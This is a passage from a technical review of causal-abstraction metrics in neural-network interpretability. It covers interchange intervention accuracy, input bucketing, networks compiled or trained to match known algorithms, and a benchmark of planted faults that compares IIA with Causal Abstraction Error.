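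Li and colleagues copied the full activation vector at the last word in layer 15, for all pairs among 512 prompts. Only 24% of the pairs were linked. The target bucket contained mostly prompts about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 (counting from zero), and the other bucket contained mostly prompts about positions 3 to 8. The search had no information about positions, yet it recovered the pattern the earlier researchers had found by inspecting each position.

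This is good evidence that a network can partially implement an algorithm. The positions in the target bucket differ, so most swaps there should change the model's answer. If the four positions are equally common, swaps that had no effect would score only about 25%.

Li and colleagues then trained two classifiers to predict the buckets. The one that saw only the position learned to select positions 0, 1, 2 and 9. Among the prompts it selected, 90% of swaps succeeded and 81% of pairs were linked. (If failures in the two directions are independent, the share of linked pairs should be the square of the IIA, and 0.9² is 0.81.) For the classifier that used SAE features, 98% of swaps succeeded and 97% of pairs were linked. They infer that the model's own representations encode the boundary between the buckets. That is plausible, but a classifier can also raise its score by being more selective,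 so comparing them fairly requires knowing how many prompts each one selected.

The factual-recall results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used the RAVEL questions about cities to look for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds a city's language. They used a variant of DAS that also trains the swap to leave other attributes, such as the continent, unchanged. The subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, and about 10% of pairs were linked. The search produced one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remaining cities had a very low IIA.

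Li and colleagues call the subspace highly faithful for English and Spanish, though not for language in general. The evidence doesn't support the claim about English and Spanish. If the base and source cities are both English-speaking, the algorithm predicts that the swap changes nothing, so an intervention that did nothing would score 100%. The two buckets may show only that the swap does little damage, and the 14.3% could come mostly from pairs of cities that share a language. The 2021 rule would have excluded any single-language bucket, because it contains no impactful pair.

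### Combining several simple algorithms

Bucketing leaves some inputs unexplained. Pîslar and colleagues instead assign those inputs to a different algorithm, reasoning that a network may be at different stages of a computation for different inputs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly on all 1,000 inputs. They then tested seven algorithms, each with one causal variable. The variable stores a single number (*x*, *y* or *z*) in three of the algorithms, the sum of two numbers in another three, and the total in the last. The last algorithm is trivial, since every network that gets the sums right has to represent the total somewhere, and it scored 100% at every layer. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each of the three numbers, and by layer 11 it could find only the total. In the layers between, all the non-trivial algorithms got intermediate scores,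 and the two that store *x* + *y* and *z* scored highest.

A combined algorithm divides the inputs into cells and assigns one simple algorithm to each. In an invented example, the network adds *x* and *y* first when *x* is at most 3, adds *y* and *z* first when *x* is 4 to 6, and adds all three numbers at once when *x* is more than 6. For each input, the variables of the algorithms not assigned to its cell are empty.

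To find the cells, Pîslar and colleagues make all the swaps for each algorithm and choose a minimum IIA. For each algorithm, they add inputs to a group, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, as long as the IIA within the group stays above the minimum. They keep the largest group and repeat the process with the remaining inputs. They assign any inputs left at the end to the trivial algorithm.

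The strength of a hypothesis is the share of inputs it assigns to a non-trivial algorithm. Strength trades off against IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives 100% IIA but zero strength, while assigning every input to one non-trivial algorithm gives 100% strength but may give low IIA.

In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum IIA was between 0.9 and 1. For example, storing *z* for some inputs and *y* + *z* for others did better than either alone. The advantage disappeared at a minimum of 0.8. The procedure starts from the best single algorithm's group of inputs and can only add to it, so a combination can't do worse, and the size of the gain matters more than its existence. The addition scores are hard to get by accident, because an intervention that changes nothing gives the right answer for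 at most 10% of swaps.

The second task was to evaluate Boolean expressions of the form OP₁(OP₂(*X*) B OP₃(*Y*)). Each OP either negates its input or leaves it unchanged, and B is "and" or "or", which makes 64 inputs. The network could evaluate the inside first, or move the outer negation inwards, so that "not (not *X* and *Y*)" becomes "*X* or not *Y*". Pîslar and colleagues analysed layer 10 of a GPT-2 small model that solves the task perfectly. The table gives the share of inputs covered at an IIA of 100%, next to the share that doing nothing would cover.

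| Causal variables | GPT-2 small | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| *X* alone, or OP₂(*X*) alone | 50% or less | 50% |
| *X* for some inputs, OP₂(*X*) for others | 75% | 75% |
| OP₂ alone, or OP₁(OP₂(*X*)) alone | below 50% | 50% |
| OP₂ for some inputs, OP₁(OP₂(*X*)) for others | 88% | 75% |

Doing nothing scores so well because *X* often can't affect the answer. If B is "and" and the other side is False, or B is "or" and the other side is True, the result is the same whatever *X* is. This covers 32 of the 64 inputs, so swapping *X* among them never changes the algorithm's answer. For 16 of the other 32, OP₂(*X*) is True, so swapping *X* among those 16 changes nothing either. Together the two groups make up 48 inputs, or 75%.

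An intervention with no effect scores about 75% for each variable in the table. Pîslar and colleagues give a rise from 50% to 75% as an example of what combining algorithms achieves, but that 75% is no better than this baseline. The 88% is better than the baseline by eight inputs. At a minimum IIA of 0.8, each individual algorithm covered all the inputs, but that minimum is only about five points above the baseline.

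A combined algorithm also makes fewer predictions than its strength suggests. If the base and source inputs are in different cells, the source has no value for the variable that the base uses, so there is nothing to swap. IIA therefore covers only swaps between inputs in the same cell, which leaves half of all pairs untested when there are two cells of equal size.

### Choosing inputs after seeing the scores

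Both methods select inputs whose swaps succeeded and then score swaps on those same inputs. A thorough enough search would therefore find some group with a high score even in a noisy network.

The size of the group that luck alone can produce is a known quantity in graph theory. Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2018), in *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, consider *n* points in which each pair is linked independently with probability *p*, and look for the largest group in which at least a share γ of pairs is linked. For large *n*, its size is almost certainly one of the two whole numbers closest to

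$$
\frac{2}{\alpha}\Big(\ln n - \ln\ln n + \ln\frac{e\,\alpha}{2}\Big) + \frac{1}{2},
\qquad
\alpha = \gamma \ln\frac{\gamma}{p} + (1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{1-p}.
$$

Computer experiments suggest that the formula is already quite accurate for 50 or 100 points. For a noisy network with an IIA of 0.78 and 512 inputs, 61% of pairs are linked if the two directions fail independently. At a threshold of 98%, the formula then gives a group of 19 or 20 inputs, so noise alone could produce a bucket of 20.

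Most of the groups above are too large to be explained by luck. In the logic task, "*o*₁ and *o*₂" is False for three quarters of the inputs. In the entity-binding task, only 24% of pairs were linked, so luck would produce a group of eight or nine prompts. Four of the ten positions would contain about 200 prompts if the positions are equally common. In the 2020 study, Geiger and colleagues calculated that if swaps had random effects, they would expect fewer than 10⁻⁸ perfect groups with more than 20 examples.

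However, real failures aren't independent. Some inputs have answers that hardly any swap can change, and these inputs will cluster together whatever algorithm the researcher tests. The formula can rule out pure noise, but it can't show that the inputs group together because of the algorithm.

Testing a classifier on held-out inputs addresses the worry about noise better. If inputs were in the bucket only by chance, their features would not predict membership, and a classifier trained on some inputs would fail on others. In the logic task, Li and colleagues trained on 80% of the inputs and tested on the rest. The classifiers predicted membership well, and the one based on truth values mostly agreed with the one based on SAE features. Accuracy also needs a baseline. The SAE classifier for languages was right 90% of the time, but if most cities were in the "other languages" bucket, always guessing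 that bucket would also score well.

A classifier that predicts membership may still fail on new swaps. To test this, a researcher lets the classifier choose new inputs, swaps among them, and reports the group's IIA, its do-nothing baseline and the share of inputs chosen. The IIAs for the entity-binding classifiers come closest to this test. Under the position rule, 81% of pairs were linked, compared with at least 98% in the bucket the search had selected. This gap is a rough upper limit on how much the selection inflated the result, since some of it must come from the rule being too simple.

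No classifier can correct for a trivial bucket. A classifier can easily predict "English-speaking city" from a model's activations, and new English-speaking cities will pass the swap tests as reliably as the old ones did, because swapping among them leaves the language the same.

Pîslar and colleagues use the same swaps to build their cells and to score them. They can't test on new inputs, because their graphs already include all 1,000 sums and all 64 logical expressions. But they could build the cells from some of the swaps and check whether the IIA stays above the chosen minimum on the rest.

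## Whether the score rejects wrong algorithms when the mechanism is known

Nobody knows exactly how Llama adds two numbers, so nobody can check whether an IIA for one of its supposed variables is right. That check requires networks whose mechanism is already known, so researchers can test whether the score is high for the true algorithm and clearly lower for false ones. Researchers have made such networks by translating a program into weights, or by training a network until its outputs under swaps match those of a chosen algorithm.

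### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short program into a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to ones a transformer can carry out. One RASP program ranks the items in a list by counting how many other items are smaller, so the list 3, 1, 2 gives the ranks 2, 0, 1. Tracr calculates the weights from the program without any training, so we know which algorithm the network follows and where it keeps each intermediate result.

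These networks differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of the networks' weights and activations are zero and that only a small part of the activations is used for the task. Their features also never share neurons, so they don't have the problem that rotations and DAS were invented to solve. A score could therefore work perfectly on these networks and still fail on a language model.

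### Training a network to match an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues introduced the other method, interchange intervention training, in 2022. It uses the same swaps as DAS, but it fixes the alignment and adjusts the network's weights instead. In the notation of the IIA formula, training minimises

$$
\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b),\;\; \mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)\Big),
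$$

where Loss is small if the network gives the algorithm's answer after the swap. The weights before the swapped location receive two corrections at each step, one through the run on the base input and one through the run on the source input, because both runs contribute to the final output. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs, the algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of the network.

One of their test tasks shows how much this guarantee depends on the inputs. Each input is a square of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to one of the others: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. Geiger and colleagues left certain digits out of certain positions during training. For example, no training image had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. They then tested an image-recognition network on the missing combinations, aligning each of the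 four digits with a quarter of an early layer.

| Training method | Accuracy, training inputs | Accuracy, new combinations | IIA, training inputs | IIA, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Matching swaps within each position | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Matching swaps within and between positions | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |

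The middle row shows the version that follows directly from the definition of IIA. Its IIA was nearly perfect on the training inputs, but the network failed on almost every new combination. The network learned to recognise a 2 at the top right only when Geiger and colleagues also copied digits from one position to another, which makes sense because all four variables hold the same kind of value.

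The ordinary network's 88.80% is also less impressive than it looks. If the remaining digits are equally common and the four variables count equally, an intervention that does nothing would score about 63% on the training inputs, since most swaps change a digit that the pointer doesn't select.

### Penalising parts that should do nothing

Interchange intervention training never intervenes on the parts of a network that have no variable assigned to them, so those parts can do anything that doesn't change the results of the swaps. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network with three hidden nodes, only one of which the alignment uses. Suppose the nodes hold 3*x*, *x* and −*x*, and the network adds them up and then adds 2. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping the aligned node gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. The outputs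 match for every pair, so IIA is 100%. But swapping only the node that holds *x* changes the output from 5 to 8, although the alignment gives that node no role.

Their remedy, strict interchange intervention training, adds a second loss. It swaps a part *U* that has no assigned variable and penalises any departure from $y_b$, the correct answer for the base input:

$$
\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\;\; \mathcal{N}_{U \leftarrow U(s)}(b)\Big).
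$$

A third loss keeps the network accurate on ordinary inputs. Gupta and colleagues used this method to build 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the algorithm came from a Tracr network. They gave each of these transformers up to four attention heads (the parts that move information between words) per layer. They matched each head in the Tracr network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and trained the remaining heads to have no effect. The other transformer follows a simplified procedure for choosing between two names, adapted from the earlier manual analysis of GPT-2 small.

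The result was tested on the 16 main models by swapping each component in turn and measuring how often the output changed. Some components outside the intended algorithm had large effects in networks trained without the strict loss, but far smaller effects in networks trained with it, much as in the Tracr networks. The strict loss also produced weights distributed more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr weights are. It still allows an unassigned component to add a constant to the output, and it covers only inputs from the training task.

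### Why a score can't vouch for its own training

Gupta and colleagues trained the main models until they reached 100% IIA, and also 100% on the strict version, which is the share of swaps in unassigned parts that leave the output unchanged. This is reasonable for comparing methods that search for the parts of a network responsible for a task, which was their purpose. But these models can't serve as evidence that IIA works, because they count as following their algorithms only on the basis of their 100% IIA. If IIA can't detect some departure from the algorithm, training for IIA doesn't push the network to remove it, as the nodes holding *x* and −*x* show.

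These networks are more useful for testing algorithms that training did not reward. Sutter and colleagues ran such a test on their And-Or networks, and the rival algorithm scored clearly lower with rotations but not with the RevNet.

Even that comparison assumes that each network follows only the algorithm it was trained to follow, but the loss doesn't penalise agreement with other algorithms. A high score for the rival could therefore mean that the score is too lenient or that the network supports both descriptions. Tracr networks avoid the circularity problem, but a program can still have more than one correct description.

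### Many perfect fits for one small network

To find out how often several algorithms fit, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. It computes XOR, which is True when exactly one of its two inputs is True. They worked in both directions:

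- Starting from an algorithm, they tried assigning its intermediate results to every possible set of neurons and kept the alignments with an IIA of 100%.
- Starting from the network, they looked for sub-networks that compute XOR by themselves. They then listed the ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistently with its activations.

XOR has 56 formulas that use "and", "or" and "not" and are at most three steps deep, counting formulas that differ only in the order of their terms as one. Méloux and colleagues tested only two of them in their main example, and both fitted perfectly in several places. They then repeated the counts for networks of different widths, each trained on one logic gate.

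| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| XOR example: perfect alignments for the two formulas | 159 |
| XOR example: sub-networks that compute XOR by themselves | 85 |
| XOR example: consistent readings of those sub-networks | 45,543 |
| Median perfect alignments, two neurons per layer | 8 |
| Median perfect alignments, five neurons per layer | 3,700 |
| Median readings of sub-networks, two neurons per layer | 38 |
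| Median readings of sub-networks, five neurons per layer | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one reading. These alignments use whole neurons, the most restricted kind of map in this debate. The vacuity theorem depends on a map that can hold a lookup table, but here an IIA of 100% does not identify a single algorithm even without such a map.

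The 159 is not typical, though. Networks with three neurons per layer, trained on a single gate, averaged about ten perfect alignments across 2.7 formulas. Some of these formulas are also the same algorithm in different notation. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all four formulas that fit, with 12 alignments between them. One formula computes "*A* or *B*" and "not both", and returns True if both results are True. Another computes "*A* and *B*" and "neither", and returns True if both results are False. Each intermediate result in one formula is the negation of a result in the other, and the alignments place each result and its negation on the same neurons. A swap copies activations regardless of which value means True, so IIA can never separate these two formulas.

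The other two formulas are related in the same way, so the list contains two algorithms and six alignments. Both algorithms compute "and" and "or" in the first layer, and they differ in whether the network uses the "or" once or twice. They disagree much less than a count of four rival explanations suggests. Removing such duplicates would lower all the alignment counts, but it would almost certainly not reduce the median from 3,700 to one.

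The number of explanations fell as the networks learned more gates at once, up to four, and fell slightly when training continued to a very low loss. Méloux and colleagues suggest that larger networks might also have the problem. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that performed the same function as those layers, though this result concerns sub-networks, not IIA.

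The XOR networks came from ordinary training, so their true algorithm is unknown. The study shows that a perfect score isn't enough to choose between explanations, but not that any particular one is wrong. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, several explanations of a network may serve equally well if researchers only want to predict and control it. For researchers who want to know which explanation is right, they recommend stricter tests, including a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out.

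### Ten systems with known explanations

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) tested the scores on ten simulated systems. Each has a detailed model, a simpler explanation that experts accept, and a hand-written translation between the two. The researchers deliberately broke the match between model and explanation by changing the explanation, the translation or the system, and checked which scores detected the change.

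- Three of the systems come from computing hardware: a circuit that adds two-bit numbers, a smaller adder simulated at the level of voltages, and the 6502 microprocessor.
- The physical systems are a gas, a magnet, and heat spreading in one and two dimensions.
- The biological systems are a population of predators and prey and a network of genes in fruit-fly embryos.
- The last is a Tracr transformer that ranks the items in a list, the only neural network among the ten.

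In the adder, one broken explanation replaces XOR with OR. Another inverts an internal carry and corrects the mistake later, so its final answers are right.

Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty scores. Some measure only whether outputs agree. Others compare how strongly each input affects the output, or what information can be read from the system's internal states. The rest, including IIA, are causal scores, which compare the two models after interventions. To count as good, a score converted to an error between 0 and 1 had to be at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for an invalid one. They chose these limits after seeing the results on the same systems, so the limits may suit this benchmark better than others. Only the causal group reliably separated valid from invalid explanations. Many of the other scores applied to only a few systems or gave large errors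 to correct explanations.

### Six planted faults

The harder test uses six small systems in which the wrong explanation either can't be distinguished from the right one on ordinary inputs or fails only after particular interventions. Méloux and colleagues ran each score 100 times on the valid and the invalid version and checked whether the results differed significantly. The table also includes their own score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), with and without its test of the parts an explanation leaves out.

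| Planted fault | IIA | CAE without the test of left-out parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resource missing from the explanation scales the final number of prey | missed | missed | found |
| A hidden backup path can make the output True | missed | missed | found |
| The explanation has the wrong intermediate value and corrects it later | missed | found | found |
| The explanation includes a step that has no effect in the system | found | found | found |
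| The explanation is wrong about a value that no input produces | found | found | found |
| The explanation ignores a step that does affect the output | missed | found | found |

IIA rejected two of the six false explanations. One reason it missed the others is that it compares only outputs. In the case with the wrong intermediate value, the system doubles *x* to get *m* and then adds 3. The false explanation triples *x* to get *m*, then multiplies by two thirds and adds 3. When the source input is *x* = 4, the swap copies *m* = 8 in the system and *m* = 12 in the explanation, and both output 11. The outputs agree for every swap, so IIA is 100%. A score that also compared *m* in the two models would detect the difference between 8 and 12.

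Whether IIA is at fault here depends on what the explanation claims. If *m* in the explanation can stand for 1.5 times the system's *m*, the explanation is correct. It counts as wrong only because the benchmark fixes in advance how its values translate to the system's. IIA doesn't need a fixed translation, so it can't detect a wrong one.

The other reason is that IIA never disturbs components that the explanation leaves out. In the backup-path system, the explanation is that *x* determines *m* and *m* determines the output. The real output is "*m*, or exactly one of *a* and *b*", and the explanation treats *a* and *b* as inert. In ordinary runs, *a* and *b* never activate the backup path, and swapping *m* doesn't change them, so the explanation passes.

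These reasons explain the first three misses, but not the last two rows. If *m* affects the system's output but not the explanation's, copying *m* from a different input should change only the system's output, and IIA, by definition, should detect the difference. A likely cause of the miss is that *m* affects nothing in the false explanation, so it counts there as an output instead of an intermediate variable, and a test that swaps only intermediate variables would not swap it.

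Conversely, IIA should miss the mistake about a value that no input produces. The system only ever gives *m* the values 0 and 2, and the explanation is wrong only about 1. A swap copies values that occur on actual inputs, so it should never set *m* to 1. The random noise in the simulation may be why IIA caught this mistake. Méloux and colleagues explain neither result. Someone applying the definition strictly would also find two of the six faults, but they would be the step with no effect and the ignored step.

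### Causal Abstraction Error

CAE follows the same general template as IIA: choose interventions, compare the two models after each one, and average. In this report's notation it is

$$
\mathrm{CAE} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu,\,\mu,\,u}\Big[\, D\Big(\mathcal{H}_{\nu}\big(Y \mid \tau_u(u)\big),\;\; \tau_Y\big(\mathcal{N}_{\mu}(L_Y \mid u)\big)\Big) \Big].
$$

- $\nu$ is an intervention that sets one or more high-level variables to chosen values, and $\mu$ sets the matching low-level parts to values that translate into them.
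- $u$ stands for the inputs and any random noise, and $\tau_u$ translates them for the high-level model.
- $Y$ is the set of high-level variables to compare, and $L_Y$ is the set of low-level parts that correspond to them. $\tau_Y$ translates the values of those parts into values of $Y$.
- $D$ measures the distance between the two results, and is 0 when they agree.

A perfect explanation has a CAE of 0, whereas a perfect IIA is 1. The set *Y* can include intermediate variables, and the interventions can use values that no input produces. In the example with the wrong intermediate value, setting *m* to 6 in both models gives 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation, so the fault is visible even in the output.

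Before comparing the models, the procedure can also disturb the parts that the explanation leaves out:

1. Choose how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and what values to give them, all at random.
2. For each value, pick a matching low-level value and set it in the detailed system.
3. With a chosen probability, also overwrite every left-out part of the detailed system with random noise. Numbers receive random changes, and True-or-False variables receive new random values.
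4. Run both models. The high-level model has no counterpart for the noise in step 3, so nothing changes there.
5. Translate the system's result and compare it with the explanation's. If the noise has shifted the result, the error goes up.

In the backup-path system, random values for *a* and *b* differ half the time. When they differ, the output is True whatever *m* is, so the explanation is wrong if *m* is False. If *m* is False half the time, a quarter of these disturbances expose the fault.

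This test is harsher than the strict swaps in *InterpBench*, which copy the left-out parts from another ordinary run. Those swaps would catch the nodes holding *x* and −*x*, whose values differ between inputs, but would miss the backup path, which no ordinary run activates. Random noise reaches it by producing states that the system doesn't reach by itself. Researchers studying hidden pathways in language models also disagree about whether such a path makes an explanation wrong, and the benchmark settles the question by definition.

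The noise can also harm the test. For the value that no input produces, the full CAE took longer to find the fault than the version without noise, because the noise sometimes raised the error of the correct explanation too.

The evidence for the test of left-out parts is also narrower than the use of ten systems suggests, because most of them leave nothing out for the test to disturb. Méloux and colleagues name only the logic circuit and the gene network as exceptions, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the logic circuit as leaving nothing out. The support therefore comes mostly from the hidden resource and the backup path, which they built for this purpose.

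#### Degrees of error in a gas

The gas simulation can test whether an intermediate CAE reflects how well a law fits the system, because physicists know where the simple gas laws break down. The ideal gas law ignores forces between particles, so it should work for a thin gas and fail for a dense one, and its error did rise steadily with density. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for particle size and attraction, stayed accurate up to higher densities, but both failed almost completely above 0.45 in the simulation's units. When Méloux and colleagues distorted the ideal gas law by raising the temperature to a power other than 1, the error rose from near zero to about 0.7 at a power of 0.5 and about 0.42 at 1.5.

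Small differences between explanations were less reliable. The paper describes the van der Waals equation as slightly better in most conditions for a thin gas, but its results show a lower error only when predicting pressure (0.0135 against 0.0231). The error was higher when predicting volume (0.0520 against 0.0397) and temperature (0.0435 against 0.0278). Each value comes from ten samples, so these gaps may be noise.

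### How many interventions it takes

For most systems, CAE needed about 30 random interventions to separate the broken version from the intact one nearly every time. It needed more for the gas because that simulation is noisy. On the backup path, more interventions helped only the versions of the score that disturb the left-out parts. The others kept failing however many interventions they used.

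The figure of 30 is encouraging, but researchers usually face a harder problem. The statistical test compares the broken system's scores with those of a correct version of the same system. Someone studying a language model has no correct version and must decide from the score alone whether the error is too large.

Detecting a false explanation also takes more interventions when its mistakes are rare. Méloux and colleagues measured this on Tracr transformers that rank lists of 2 to 15 items. The false explanation was right except when the first item was the smallest, when it gave that item the highest rank instead of 0. With *ℓ* different items in random order, this happens with probability 1/*ℓ*. A 95% chance of detection took about 2.5*ℓ* interventions.

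The reason is simple probability. If a wrong rule shows up on a fraction *p* of inputs, *n* independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, we need

$$
n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p} \quad \text{when } p \text{ is small}.
$$

| Share of inputs on which the wrong rule shows up | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
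|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 1 in 15 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, so a larger model needs no more tests, although each test takes longer. The same formula applies to IIA, with *p* as the share of swaps on which the wrong algorithm gives a different output. A wrong algorithm that differs from the right one on one swap in a thousand will usually score 100% on a sample of 500 pairs. Statistical guarantees for sampled scores can only put an upper limit on how common the unseen failures are.

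The formula also assumes that a single failure is enough to reject the explanation. That assumption is reasonable for a Tracr network, which should match its program every time. In a language model, even a good explanation fails on some swaps, so one more failure in a thousand would go unnoticed.

### A contrived map can still pass

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE evaluates a system, an explanation and a translation that someone has already supplied, and doesn't prevent anyone from making the translation complicated enough to pass. They say this is the same problem as the non-linear representation dilemma. Three features of their method make it harder to pass this way. Each low-level part can belong to only one high-level variable, the test of left-out parts penalises influences missing from the explanation, and setting several variables at once can expose interactions that single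 swaps miss. They say these features reduce the problem without eliminating it.

The benchmark can't measure how much of the problem remains, because its designers wrote all the translations by hand and chose sensible ones. DAS with a flexible map produces misleading scores by searching for a translation that makes a false explanation look right, and none of the experiments does such a search. Even a small change to the translation can be enough. In the intermediate-value fault, multiplying by 1.5 turns the false explanation into a valid one.

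Méloux and colleagues also suggest searching for new explanations by minimising CAE. As with training on IIA, a low error would then no longer be independent evidence for the explanation found. Testing such a search would mean repeating the planted-fault tests with the search included and counting how often it finds a translation that hides the fault.
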